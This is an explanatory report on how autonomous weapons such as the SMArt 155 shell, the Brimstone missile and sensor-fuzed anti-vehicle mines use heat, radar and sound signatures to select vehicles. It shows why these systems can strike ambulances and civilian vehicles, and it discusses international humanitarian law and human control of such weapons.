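# How Autonomous Weapons Can Mistake Ambulances and Civilian Vehicles for Military Targets

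## How sensors turn a vehicle into a target

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and strikes a target from sensor data without a further human decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), counts landmines among them, along with munitions that fire when their sensors detect a target, some drones that circle over an area before striking, and guns that defend ships against missiles. All of them respond to a signature, the pattern an object produces in a sensor, such as its heat, radar echo, sound or ground vibration. An ambulance, a bus or a farmer's lorry can produce nearly the same signature as a military vehicle. People who approve strikes from a screen face the same difficulty, since the screen often shows them the same sensor data.

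If an armoured ambulance and a troop carrier with similar hulls and warm diesel engines drive along the same road at night, the image from a missile's thermal seeker (a heat-sensitive camera in its nose) will show two warm boxes of equal size. The red cross on each side of the ambulance barely shows in the image because it is the same temperature as the metal around it. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) includes a photograph of a similar real pair, two British FV434 armoured vehicles, one belonging to army engineers and the other to medics, with little but small emblems to tell them apart.

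### What each sensor measures

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that every surface gives off. The power radiated per square metre rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature:

M = εσT⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvin, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth), and ε is the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 for how well the surface radiates. Ordinary paint has an emissivity of around 0.9. If the ground on a mild evening is at 290 K (17 °C) and an engine cover with the same emissivity is at 330 K (57 °C), the engine cover emits (330/290)⁴, or about 1.68, times as much as the ground. A real camera registers only a band of wavelengths, and the contrast depends on the band. The engine cover emits about 84% more than the ground at 10 micrometres and about four and a half times as much at 4 micrometres. It stands out brightly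 at both wavelengths, and equally on a tank and on a bus, because its emission depends on its temperature and emissivity and not on who owns the vehicle.

Visible-light cameras record reflected light. They give the finest detail and are the only sensors described here that can show a painted red cross. But they need a clear line of sight, and Hinck and colleagues note that they lose range at night and in bad weather. They also capture less detail at a distance. If each pixel covers a quarter of a milliradian, it spans half a metre at a range of two kilometres. At that range, a five-metre vehicle is ten pixels long, and a half-metre emblem on its side is a single pixel.

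Radar sends out a radio wave and times the echo. An echo that returns after 20 microseconds has come from an object three kilometres away. The receiver can also measure the object's direction and speed. The strength of the echo depends partly on the object's size and how well it reflects radio waves. A steel-sided lorry reflects them very well.

The remaining sensors work without images. A microphone picks up sound, and a big diesel engine sounds similar in a lorry and in an armoured carrier. A seismic sensor picks up ground tremors, which vary with a vehicle's weight and speed and with whether it runs on wheels or tracks. A magnetic sensor measures how a large mass of steel distorts the Earth's magnetic field nearby. These sensors can distinguish a heavy tracked vehicle from a family car fairly well, but they cannot identify who is inside.

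Designers can combine several sensors, a technique known as sensor data fusion, to get a more accurate result than any one of them gives. This helps distinguish the bus from a tank, because the bus may be as warm but is taller, has no tracks and returns a different radar echo. It helps much less with the ambulance on the night road, which resembles the troop carrier in heat, radar echo, sound, weight and steel.

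### From detection to firing

In all such weapons, according to *Target profiles* (2019) by the British organisation Article 36, sensors produce data, a machine analyses the data, and force follows if the analysis meets certain conditions. Most potential errors with vehicles occur in the analysis, which is done by software called automatic target recognition (ATR). ATR finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as "tank" or "pickup".

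In the first step, detection, the software separates an object from its background. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023) lists cues it uses in an image, such as strong contrast, hard edges, bright spots and odd texture. On the night road, this step produces two patches of warm pixels.

The software then classifies each patch. An older method, which *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) traces back to the 1970s, compares the patch with a library of stored signatures and reports either a match or no match. The criteria were crude, often just shape and height for tanks, and false detections rose in bad weather or against cluttered backgrounds. Newer software uses neural networks, which developers train on thousands of labelled images until the networks can pick out regularities for themselves. Such a network typically returns a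 score for each class, perhaps 0.93 for "armoured vehicle" and 0.05 for "lorry". Neural networks perform better, but often nobody can say which features produced the score, and Article 36 points out that an object that triggers a false match may look nothing like the target to a human.

The third step compares the result with the target profile, the set of sensor readings that the weapon's makers have built or trained it to treat as a target. A profile can be as simple as a weight. An anti-vehicle mine may go off under anything pressing on it with more than about 150 kilograms. A profile can also be the heat shape of a tank, or a class label combined with a minimum score. The weapon fires if the readings fit the profile, as they do for both of the warm boxes on the road, and any other conditions are met, such as the object being inside the assigned area.

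A target profile is always an approximation of the commander's intended target. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. The commander wants to hit enemy armour, but every civilian vehicle with a warm engine also fits the profile, so the result depends on which vehicles are in the area. Suppose four armoured vehicles and twelve lorries are moving through a valley, and the weapon strikes the first match it detects. If each vehicle is equally likely to be detected first, the weapon has a 75% chance of hitting a lorry without any malfunction.

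A narrower profile reduces such hits but also misses real targets whose readings fall slightly outside it. A maker who tests an engine-heat profile only on armoured vehicles will get excellent results, and could then mislead a commander by saying that the weapon attacks armoured vehicles.

### Class errors and status errors

Two kinds of error can lead an autonomous weapon to attack an ambulance or a civilian vehicle. In a class error, the software puts the object in the wrong class, such as when it labels a bus as an armoured vehicle. In a status error, the software gets the class right but misses the object's protected status, such as when it correctly labels an armoured ambulance as an armoured vehicle and the weapon fires on it.

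The legal scholar Aurel Sari makes a similar distinction in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Sari observes that mobile rocket launchers may be military objectives as a class, but that this does not establish whether the particular object a sensor has detected is a launcher or a lorry. A separate check is whether any rule forbids attacking that object, for example because it has special protection.

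Better software helps with class errors. More training images, finer resolution or an extra sensor can all pull the bus and the tank apart, because the two really do differ in ways that sensors measure. A status error is another matter. Say that ten armoured vehicles use the road each night and one of them is an ambulance. If ambulance and carriers give the same spread of readings, then for any reading x

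P(x | ambulance) = P(x | carrier)

and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(ambulance | x) = P(ambulance) = 1/10

If one of ten armoured vehicles is an ambulance, a flawless classifier would correctly label all ten "armoured vehicle". The probability that any given one is the ambulance would still be one in ten, and the ambulance would be as exposed as before.

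Software could be trained to recognize ambulances as a separate class by finding the red cross. This could work in daylight, at short range, with a clean emblem facing the camera, but Article 36 raises two objections. First, many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, and their markings are more or less visible depending on conditions, so the software would miss some. The second objection seems stronger. The law presumes that an object is civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, but a weapon that holds fire only for objects on a protected list makes civilians responsible for looking protected.

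Status errors also affect ordinary civilian vehicles. Many armed groups drive pickups, so a target profile may include them. A system using that profile can correctly identify a family's vehicle as a pickup and still attack it.

### Which vehicles the law protects

Under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, a civilian vehicle may not be attacked unless it becomes a military objective. *When loss of protection does not permit attack* (Jourdan, 2026) sets out the two-part test. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A lorry taking shells to a gun battery will normally meet both conditions. The next day it may be carrying flour to a bakery and meet neither, though its thermal image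 has not changed.

Medical vehicles have specific protections in addition to the general rules that shield civilian healthcare transport, and Chatham House, the London policy institute, treats the two separately. The specific protections cover vehicles that fit the definition in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. That definition, which Jourdan quotes, includes any vehicle, "military or civilian", that is assigned only to medical transport and controlled by a competent authority on one side of the conflict. An army's own ambulance therefore qualifies. A target profile that consists of armoured hulls rests on the idea that armoured vehicles are military objectives by their nature, but armoured ambulances are an exception.

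Medical transports lose their protection only if they commit "acts harmful to the enemy" outside their humanitarian function, and only after a due warning has gone unheeded, according to the ICRC's *Medical facilities* (2025). Moving able-bodied troops or ammunition would clearly count as such an act. Many things that might look suspicious from the air do not. Jourdan lists medical staff with light weapons for self-defence, armed escorts, rifles that medics have taken from the wounded, and soldiers present for medical reasons. An ambulance that breaks down on a bridge of military importance and blocks it also keeps its protection.

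Lawyers disagree about what follows when a medical facility or vehicle loses its special protection. According to the ICRC's commentary on the First Geneva Convention, it is hard to conceive of a harmful act that would not also make a medical facility a military objective. Jourdan gives the example of a hospital whose staff hand out leaflets urging patients to enlist, which contributes too indirectly to the war to justify an attack. On this view, a medical vehicle may be attacked only if it has both lost its special protection and become a military objective. The wounded, and medical staff who took no part in the harmful act, keep their own protection.

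The dispute makes little difference to a weapon that works from signatures. On either view, the answer depends on what the vehicle is carrying, whether anyone sent a warning, and how long the crew had to comply, and heat, shape and sound do not reveal these facts. They are part of what can be called context information, meaning what is known about a vehicle beyond its signature, such as its route, markings, occupants and notified movements. If this information is used at all, a person will usually have supplied it.

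### Where a person can step in

That person, the human controller, can approve, refuse or abort a strike. Boulanin and Verbruggen reproduce a Human Rights Watch typology of three arrangements, which differ in practice in what happens if the controller does nothing.

With a human "in the loop", the software may find, track and rank targets, but a person has to approve each strike, so the system is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. Approval gives the best chance of catching a status error, but only if the controller has information about the context. A controller who has only the thermal image sees both an ambulance and a military vehicle as warm boxes.

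When a human is "on the loop", the weapon fires unless the person supervising it aborts the strike. The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons now work under this kind of real-time supervision, and that armed forces generally use them only against targets such as incoming missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. The arrangement makes sense against missiles because a person would be too slow to approve each shot. On a road with mixed traffic, the supervisor would have to recognise an ambulance and stop the strike within a few seconds.

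With a human "out of the loop", a person launches the weapon, which then selects and strikes without further input.

It has always been hard to establish how common each arrangement is. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen counted 154 military systems with some automated targeting function. In 50 of them the software only advised a person, who made the decision, while 49 could attack without an operator's direct involvement. Public sources were unclear about another 31, and most of the rest were unarmed. Kayser and Pletsch judged in 2023 that a person approved attacks by most loitering munitions (drones that circle in search of a target and then crash into it), but that this step could easily be removed. An investigator examining a burnt-out vehicle may be unable to tell whether the weapon needed a person's approval to attack.

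Diplomats still disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. According to Sari, the draft text before the UN expert group in June 2026 covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention, and excludes those where people determine the specific target or group of targets. Some fear that a weapon might fall outside this definition just because an operator approves whatever the machine proposes. The worry is fair, because a controller with two seconds and a thermal image can approve or reject a target but adds hardly any information.

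Someone who launches a weapon of the third kind has to do all the checking beforehand. The ICRC says that users of autonomous weapons do not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where. They have to foresee every vehicle that might fit the target profile anywhere in the area while the weapon is active, including an ambulance that sets out after the launch.

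## Shells and missiles that search for armoured vehicles

The SMArt 155 is a German artillery shell that releases two submunitions, smaller weapons that each search the ground for a vehicle and strike it without a further human decision. This makes it an autonomous weapon, and the gun crew must finish its checks before firing. Brimstone, a British missile that aircraft fire at tanks, can also select its own target by radar, though crews now have a version that lets them pick the target with a laser.

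### How the shell finds a vehicle

The crew aims at an area where it expects armoured vehicles. General Dynamics' *SMArt 155* (2017), a data sheet for American buyers, gives a maximum range of 22 kilometres and recommends the shell for targets whose position is uncertain. A time fuse makes the shell eject its two submunitions over the area. Each falls slowly under a parachute and spins, with its sensors pointing down and slightly to one side. The spin sweeps their view in a circle that shrinks as the submunition drops.

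*Quo Vadis after Cluster Munitions* (Wich, 2008), a conference presentation by the manufacturer Diehl BGT, states that the search starts 150 metres above the ground and covers about 35,000 square metres. That is roughly the area of five football pitches, or of a circle with a radius of 106 metres. Hinck and colleagues give a radius of around 150 metres, which would double the area.

A submunition has an infrared sensor, a radar with a wavelength of about three millimetres, and a radiometer, which sends nothing out and measures the faint millimetre waves that come off every surface. Some of these waves are the surface's own emission and some are a reflection of the sky, which gives a "brightness temperature" of

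T_B = εT + (1 − ε)T_sky

where T is the surface's real temperature and ε its emissivity at that wavelength. Take ground at 290 K with an emissivity of 0.93, a metal roof at the same temperature with an emissivity of 0.05, and a clear sky that is as bright as a surface at 80 K. The ground then reads about 275 K and the roof about 90 K. The roof shows up as a very cold patch because it mirrors the sky, even with a hot engine underneath. Any large metal roof does the same, whether it belongs to a tank, a lorry or a shed.

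The warhead points almost exactly where the sensors point. If the readings match the target profile, the warhead explodes and turns a metal disc into a fast slug that strikes the vehicle from above, where its armour is thinnest. Wich lists firing on the first pass as a feature, so the submunition does not check the target again, and Hinck and colleagues confirm that no human has to approve the shot. If nothing matches, the submunition destroys itself.

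Boulanin and Verbruggen doubt that guided munitions in general are autonomous weapons, since a person normally assigns the target in advance. A crew firing SMArt 155 shells assigns only an area of ground, and the vehicles in it can change while a shell is in flight. A shell takes about a minute to fly 22 kilometres. In that time a vehicle moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 670 metres, which is three times the width of the search circle by Wich's figures. An ambulance may therefore have entered the area after the carrier that an observer reported has left.

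### Two criteria out of three

Hinck and colleagues describe a target profile with three independent criteria, which are the object's shape, material properties and temperature, and say that an object meeting two of them is a target. The real thresholds are not public, so examples can test only the rule as described, not the shell that armies use. The examples here assume that "shape" means the outline of an armoured vehicle from above, "material" means a large metal surface, and "temperature" means a hot spot about the size of an engine.

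| Object | Shape | Material | Temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, engine running | yes | yes | yes | fires |
| Tank, engine cold | yes | yes | no | fires |
| Armoured ambulance, engine running | yes | yes | yes | fires |
| Armoured ambulance, engine cold | yes | yes | no | fires |
| City bus, metal roof, warm engine | no | yes | yes | fires |
| City bus, plastic roof, warm engine | no | no | yes | does not fire |
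| Burnt-out tank, outline intact | yes | yes | no | fires |
| Burnt-out tank, turret blown off | no | yes | no | does not fire |

A designer might require a target to meet only two of the three criteria of metal, warmth and shape because tank crews switch off their engines and hang netting over the hull, and a weapon that required all three would miss those tanks. But under the same rule a bus also qualifies as a target, because it is metal and warm, even though it looks nothing like a tank.

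The trade can be put in numbers. If an object meets the three criteria with probabilities s, m and t, and these are independent, its chance of meeting at least two is

P = sm + st + mt − 2smt

If a tank meets each criterion 90% of the time, the two-out-of-three rule catches it 97% of the time, and a rule that demands all three catches it 73% of the time. If a metal-roofed bus has a 10% chance of meeting the shape criterion, 80% for material and 90% for temperature, the looser rule fires on it 75% of the time and the stricter one 7%. These probabilities are invented, but any designer who wants to spare most of the buses must accept missing many of the tanks. The stricter rule gives no such protection to an armoured ambulance whose readings match those of the weapon's targets, because it lowers the chance of hitting the ambulance only as much as the chance of hitting a target.

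Attacking a burnt-out tank wastes a shell and can hurt people, because wrecks attract them. Kayser and Pletsch mention civilians looking for scrap metal on a destroyed tank as a situation that target recognition software may have to handle. People on the hull don't change its outline or its metal very much.

Other descriptions of the shell differ. In Defense Update's *SMArt Sensor-Fuzed Amunition for 155mm guns*, the warhead fires once an infrared sensor and a millimetre-wave sensor both indicate a target. By that account, the cold wreck is safe but the metal-roofed bus is still in danger. *SMArt 155 or 155 BONUS* (2022), from the Ukrainian news site Mezha, describes the shell comparing potential targets with a database of enemy equipment, which might well exclude the bus. An armoured ambulance with its engine running counts as a target under all three accounts, provided the target profile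 includes the type of vehicle it is built on.

Some munitions collect less information about their targets. Hinck and colleagues cite the Strix, which finds targets using infrared in the 3 to 5 micrometre band and has no radiometer to check for metal. Warm engines, including those of buses, stand out very strongly in that band.

### Ambulances on a combat vehicle's hull

Software with a stricter test of shape could distinguish a city bus, which is about twelve metres long, from an M113, an American armoured carrier about five metres long. An armoured ambulance is harder to distinguish from a combat vehicle because the M113 is used as both. Hinck and colleagues name three other vehicles that armies use in both combat and medical roles: the British FV432 and the German Boxer and Fuchs.

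The medical and troop-carrying versions of an armoured vehicle share a hull, so their length, width and metal surfaces are much the same. The medical version normally keeps the same engine too, so its hot spot is in the same place and it makes the same noise. The Boxer, for example, has a driving unit that contains the engine and takes interchangeable rear modules. Replacing the troop module with an ambulance module leaves the source of the heat where it was.

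A red cross painted on the roof barely shows up on infrared sensors, and millimetre waves pass through the paint almost unchanged. These submunitions could therefore detect an emblem only if it were made of different materials or had a transmitter.

Ambulance versions of armoured vehicles usually have no gun mount, and some have a higher roof. A designer could try to make the shell spare vehicles with these features, but it would then also spare many command vehicles and ammunition carriers, which often have no large gun and may have a raised roof as well. The army that buys the shell will want to hit those vehicles.

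Armoured ambulances also work close to the shell's intended targets, because they collect the wounded from places where armoured vehicles have been hit. If a battery fires at the same area again ten minutes after its first strike, an ambulance that has come for the crews may well be inside the search circle.

If the shell's target profile included only tanks, with their large turrets and long guns, the shell would not attack M113 and FV432 ambulances, but it would not attack any troop carriers either.

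### What the footage from Ukraine can show

Ukraine received the SMArt 155 shell in 2022. Overt Defense's *155mm PzH 2000 Self-Propelled Artillery (and SMArt ammunition) in Action in Ukraine* (2022) reported its use that July, alongside an initial twelve German-made howitzers from Germany and the Netherlands. It is harder to tell which individual strikes used it. That month, Mezha could not establish whether a strike video showed a SMArt 155 or a BONUS, a similar shell whose two submunitions descend on small winglets instead of a parachute. Militarnyi's *Germany handed over precision guided ammunition to Ukraine* notes that a German aid list included precision artillery shells but did not specify the type.

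The Armourer's Bench's *Top Attack SMArt155 In Ukraine* collects clips, including one from Ukraine's 26th Artillery Brigade that supposedly shows a SMArt munition striking two Russian vehicles. It calls the lack of easily verifiable videos unfortunate.

Published clips of SMArt 155 strikes are a poor way to find mistakes, because the brigade that fired the shell often chooses what to publish and has no reason to release a strike on an ambulance. Drone footage of a burning hull also may not show which version of the vehicle was hit. Even if nobody had published a case of the shell hitting the wrong vehicle, that would be weak evidence that it has not happened.

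### The makers' case and the cluster munition treaty

Diehl BGT presented the SMArt 155 shell as a replacement for an older kind of munition that scatters many small unguided bomblets over an area. Bomblets that fail to explode can kill people years later. The SMArt 155 has two submunitions, and General Dynamics lists two separate self-destruction mechanisms to avoid leaving live explosives behind. A bus driver in the target area is clearly safer with two submunitions that might ignore the bus than with many bomblets that strike whatever is there.

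The Convention on Cluster Munitions, a 2008 treaty, bans most weapons that scatter explosive submunitions, but Article 2 exempts munitions that meet five conditions. A munition must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each weighing more than four kilograms and designed to detect and engage "a single target object". Each submunition must also have an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic feature that deactivates it. The SMArt 155 appears to qualify. The online encyclopedia article *SMArt 155* reports that the German defence ministry does not regard it as a banned submunition, but that critics expect it to affect civilians in similar ways to banned munitions. General Dynamics says that the shell also meets the US Defense Department's cluster munition policy.

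None of the five conditions requires the single target object to be military, and an ambulance is a single object too. The conditions deal with the spread of explosions and with duds. Whether a particular strike is lawful depends on the general rules on attacks, which apply to every weapon.

Self-destruction has a similar limit. The trade site Army Technology, reporting an Australian purchase, wrote that the mechanism activates if the submunition detects no target, "eliminating the potential threat to civilians". The mechanism greatly reduces the danger from unexploded munitions, but it does not protect people in a bus that the sensors have identified as a target, because the submunition has then already fired.

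The makers also claim that the target profile is narrow. Army Recognition, in promotional wording, credits the shell with excellent "false target rejection" but gives no rate for buses, lorries or anything else. Wich's presentation suggests a wider range of targets. It lists unprotected and lightly armoured vehicles alongside armoured ones, and advertises the warhead's effect on a sheet of mild steel 1.5 millimetres thick, not much thicker than a lorry's bodywork. This shows what the warhead can damage and does not establish what the sensors accept as a target, but a customer who wants to hit light vehicles needs a profile that includes them. For a proposed rocket version with four submunitions, Wich offered software that soldiers could load in a depot or on the launcher, so the profile might differ from one mission to the next.

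Kayser and Pletsch warn that combining several sensors makes it less clear to the user which features will trigger an attack. More sensors may therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones harder to predict. A gun crew that knows a shell responds to hot engines can at least ask about traffic on the road, but will find it much harder to know what to ask if the shell responds to a secret combination of outline, metal and heat.

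### Brimstone and the return of the human controller

With Brimstone, Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) bought a weapon that selected its own targets and then found that it could not use it in the wars it was fighting. The missile entered service in 2005 with a radar seeker that works at 94 gigahertz, the same frequency as the SMArt 155's radar. Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* gives the width of its beam as one degree, which is about 17 metres at a distance of one kilometre. That is wider than a bus is long, so much of the fine detail has to come from measurements of range. The smallest difference in range that a radar can separate is

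Δr = c / 2B

where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, the span of frequencies the radar uses. A bandwidth of 500 megahertz, to take an example, separates echoes 30 centimetres apart. Software on the missile then classifies the pattern of echoes.

Before launch, the crew sets limits on the missile's search. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a presentation by an RAF squadron's weapons leader, lists the target position, the points where the search starts and stops, the point where the missile destroys itself, and the mode of attack. Army Technology explains that the start point lets the missile pass over friendly troops without searching. Boulanin and Verbruggen add that the crew gives the missile an area rather than a specific target, and has to judge beforehand whether there are civilians in it.

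The limits confine the missile to an area, but its software selects the vehicles there. In the mode for attacking a column, each missile targets a vehicle by that vehicle's position in the line. If the third vehicle that fits the profile is an armoured ambulance, one of the missiles will target it.

The sources disagree on how well the radar can tell vehicles apart. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the missile attacks only armoured vehicles and can reject buses, cars and buildings. Defense Media Network says that a school bus full of children and a pickup full of insurgents have much the same microwave signature. Both could be true, because a radar that distinguishes tanks from civilian traffic may be unable to tell one kind of civilian vehicle from another. That distinction mattered in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the enemy often travelled in pickups. Even if the missile can reject civilian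 vehicles, this may not protect armoured ambulances, since Mulholland lists armoured personnel carriers among its intended targets.

In the RAF's 2005 trials, 21 of 22 missiles hit according to Mulholland, and 30 of 31 according to Think Defence's *Brimstone is a potent and precision-guided anti-armour missile*. The targets that Think Defence names were tanks, self-propelled guns and armoured personnel carriers, so these results reveal little about what the missile would do if a bus were in its search area.

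The rules of engagement, the orders that tell armed forces when they may fire, were the obstacle to using the missile. According to Defense Media Network, the rules for the new wars required a person to watch the target until impact. The aviation news site FlightGlobal called the radar-only seeker "incompatible" with them. In 2007 the RAF issued an urgent request for a second seeker that follows a laser. FlightGlobal reported in June 2008 that this would put a person in the loop and reduce the risk of targeting errors. According to Think Defence, the RAF also made the request because it wanted a small missile for buildings and other targets without armour. The second seeker cost about £10 million to develop, compared with £370 million for the original missile.

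With the laser, a human controller finds the vehicle, decides to attack it and keeps a laser spot on it, and the missile homes in on the reflection. For fast vehicles, the missile can use laser and radar together. The missile is not acting as an autonomous weapon in either case, because the controller has chosen the target. The controller should catch most class errors, since a bus is recognisable on a targeting screen, but catching a status error still depends on what the controller knows.

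CSIS, a research institute in Washington, dates the first combat firing to Afghanistan in June 2009, more than four years after the missile entered service. It also lists a strike near Bani Walid in Libya on 1 September 2011, in which an RAF crew destroyed a fast-moving pickup after seeing a large rocket pod on it. The crew could tell the pickup from a family's by the pod.

Two weeks later the RAF used the radar mode by itself in combat for the first time. On 15 September 2011, Tornado jets fired 22 missiles at a group of armoured vehicles near Sebha, in the Libyan desert, including 12 in one salvo from a single aircraft. This was autonomous targeting because nobody assigned a particular vehicle to each missile, but people had located the group first and aircrews chose where to send the salvo. Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire, and the Ministry of Defence thought the missiles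 had probably destroyed or badly damaged more. CSIS records no reports of collateral damage, but the published accounts do not match each of the 22 missiles to a vehicle.

The Sebha attack should also be considered separately from the success rate of more than 98% that the manufacturer, MBDA, announced for Afghanistan and Libya. Before Sebha, crews had fired the missile one at a time with laser guidance, so people had chosen most of the targets counted in that rate.

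MBDA's *Brimstone* (2018) advertises having an operator in the loop as a way to meet "restrictive rules of engagement". MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2023) still offers the fire-and-forget mode. An air force with less restrictive rules could go back to that mode without modifying the missile.

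## Mines triggered by the sound of an engine

An anti-vehicle mine also selects its target without a further human decision, sometimes years after the soldiers who laid it have left. Most react to the weight or steel of whatever passes. The Russian PTKM-1R and the American M93 Hornet react instead to engine noise and ground vibration, which gives them at least some chance of distinguishing a tank from a bus.

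### How the two mines attack

Soldiers place the PTKM-1R by hand, 5 to 50 metres from the route they expect vehicles to take. Senft's *Russian PTKM-1R Top-attack Anti-vehicle Mine Documented in Ukraine (2022)* reports that the mine's microphones and seismic sensor can detect a vehicle about 100 metres away, and that its software compares the sound and vibration with an internal database. If they match and the vehicle comes within 50 metres, the launcher tilts towards it and fires a submunition about 30 metres into the air. The submunition scans the ground with infrared and radar, and fires a metal slug down through the vehicle's roof when it detects the target. A 2022 Human Rights Watch briefing on mines in Ukraine gives a longer detection range of 200 to 300 metres.

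The published descriptions do not specify how strict the second check is. If the submunition fires on any warm metal object, it could hit a bus beside a tank even when the mine has correctly recognised the tank.

Sources disagree about which vehicles the Russian PTKM-1R mine attacks. *PTKM-1R*, a product page from the Russian state arms exporter Rosoboronexport, states that the mine attacks only armoured vehicles that fit set parameters for "noise and ground vibration". Forces News' *The PTKM-1R* reports that the mine's designers intended it to ignore civilian vehicles. But Fenix Insight's *PTKM-1R*, a munitions database entry, lists soft-skinned (unarmoured) vehicles among the mine's possible targets. None of the three sources gives test results.

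The Hornet works in much the same way. *M93 HORNET*, a 1999 fact sheet from the Federation of American Scientists, describes sensors that detect, track and classify vehicles, and a submunition with an infrared sensor that attacks from above at up to 100 metres. The basic version attacked tracked armoured vehicles, and the US Army planned a later version that could also attack wheeled vehicles.

FAS calls the Hornet "fully autonomous from final arming to target engagement", but Senft writes that a human operator confirmed each firing through a remote control unit, which would mean the Hornet was not an autonomous weapon. The FAS fact sheet also mentions a remote control unit, but for arming the mine, so the disagreement may come from confusing arming with firing. The manufacturer, Textron, built only 441 Hornets by Senft's count.

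Photographs of the PTKM-1R in Ukraine circulated on 26 April 2022. That September, The Armourer's Bench's *PTKM-1R* (2022) noted that Russia had adopted the mine on a limited basis and had released no footage of it in action. Militarnyi's *SOF operators in the Kharkiv Region captured the latest Russian PTKM-1R* (2022) reported the same month that Ukrainian special forces had captured several. These accounts show that Russian forces took the mine to Ukraine but do not identify any vehicle it hit.

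### The engine note

In a four-stroke engine, each cylinder fires once every two turns of the crankshaft. An engine with N cylinders therefore has a firing frequency, in hertz (events per second), of

f = N × rpm / 120

A 12-cylinder tank engine running at 900 revolutions per minute produces a 90 Hz tone (12 × 900 / 120). A 6-cylinder bus engine produces the same tone at 1,800 revolutions per minute (6 × 1,800 / 120). Software that measured only this tone could not distinguish the two engines.

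The rest of the sound holds more information. No two cylinders fire in exactly the same way, so an engine also produces weaker tones at multiples of the rate at which its whole cycle repeats, which is rpm/120. That rate is 7.5 Hz for the tank and 15 Hz for the bus. Dividing the firing frequency by it gives the number of cylinders:

90 / 7.5 = 12 and 90 / 15 = 6

In paper abstracts published by the optics society SPIE, the sensor engineer Gervasio Prado describes neural networks that sort vehicles by number of cylinders. This distinguishes a tank from a bus, but not a 6-cylinder bus from a 6-cylinder army lorry, or an armoured ambulance from a troop carrier with the same engine.

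Tracks add another cue, because their links produce a clatter and a tremor that no bus makes. If the links are 15 centimetres long and the vehicle moves at 30 kilometres an hour, about 56 of them hit the ground every second. But bulldozers, some farm tractors and many armoured ambulances also have tracks.

A vehicle's weight is hard to estimate from vibration. According to the SPIE abstracts, the intensity of a surface tremor is inversely proportional to distance. A vehicle 10 metres away that puts a quarter as much energy into the ground as a tank therefore produces the same reading as the tank at 40 metres. The software has to estimate the distance before it can estimate the weight, and layers in the soil complicate both estimates by reflecting the waves.

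Distance and wind remove the most useful cues first, because those are the quietest. In an invented example, the firing tone at 25 metres on a calm day is 25 decibels above the background noise, and the weaker tones are 10 decibels above it. Sound loses about 6 decibels with each doubling of distance, so at 100 metres the firing tone is 13 decibels above the background and the weaker tones are 2 decibels below it. As the vehicle approaches, the weaker tones rise above the background at about 80 metres. If wind raises the background by 10 decibels, they do not do so until 25 metres, and by then the vehicle has been within the PTKM-1R's firing range for half the approach. The order in which the tones vanish does not depend on the invented figures.

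Wind interferes less with ground vibration than with sound, so *Vehicle Classification Based on Seismic Signatures with Weighted Intrinsic Mode Functions* (2019) recommends using vibration in open country. The Hornet had sensors for both, but when testers at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona set six live Hornets against passing T-72 tanks in September 1997, three of the six missed. One fired at a tank far out of range and another fired in the wrong direction, both in gusty wind. FAS does not establish that the wind caused the misses, but it reports continuing concern about how the mine worked in windy conditions.

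In mixed traffic, the tones of several engines overlap. A microphone array can separate them by direction when the vehicles are on opposite sides of the mine, but much less well when an ambulance is driving close behind a carrier.

### Tests with two army vehicles, or with none

Much of the published work on classifying military vehicles by sound is based on one American dataset, SITEX02. Researchers recorded it in November 2001 at Twentynine Palms, California, by driving two kinds of military vehicle through a 900-by-300-metre field of sensors. *Seeing Sound* (2022) reports 209 recordings of a "dragon wagon", a heavy army lorry, and 180 of an amphibious assault vehicle, lasting about 13 seconds on average.

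*MVD* (2023), a study of vehicle sounds, lists accuracies of 96% and 97.65% for two later methods on these recordings. Always guessing "dragon wagon" would score 54%, so the software has learned to tell the two military vehicles apart. But the dataset has no civilian class. A classifier trained on it has to label a bus as one of those two vehicles, unless its designers add a rule for rejecting unfamiliar sounds. These accuracies therefore don't measure how often a mine would mistake a bus for a target.

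Civilian experiments, by contrast, lack military vehicles. *Physical Signal Classification Via Deep Neural Networks* (2018) used ordinary cars, a Ford pickup and a diesel Mercedes Sprinter, a van that many ambulance services use. The researchers put microphones and ground sensors 5 and 10 metres in front of each vehicle and a magnetic sensor 10 metres to its side. These sensors suit the problem, but 10 metres is only a tenth of the distance at which the PTKM-1R starts to detect a target.

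Recent studies mostly concern road traffic. *Integrating Vehicle Acoustic Data for Enhanced Urban Traffic Management* (2025), on traffic in Suzhou, China, cites a model that sorts vehicles into two-wheelers and three weight classes and also reached 96% on SITEX02. A bus and an army lorry would both count as heavy vehicles, so the model could classify both correctly without distinguishing between them. *Adaptive Vehicle Speed Classification via BMCNN with Reinforcement Learning-Enhanced Acoustic Processing* (2025) notes that sensitivity to noise and limited robustness still hold back large-scale acoustic traffic monitoring.

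Errors fall when software analyzes a longer stretch of sound or combines sensors. The SPIE abstracts describe a network, trained on two vehicles, that made at least a third fewer mistakes when it merged results from two or more sensors around the target. Combining sensors helps most when the mistakes are random, such as those caused by a gust of wind. If a bus's engine sounds like a target's, every sensor along the road will tend to make the same mistake.

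The best argument in the same abstracts that such mines would spare civilians is that civilian vehicles are much quieter than military ones. The Hornet relied on the "loud and distinctive signatures" of combat vehicles, and a mine set for big engines and heavy tracks should ignore a family car. But the abstracts also describe opponents who travel in converted civilian vehicles, and an army facing them will want sensors that respond to quieter engines.

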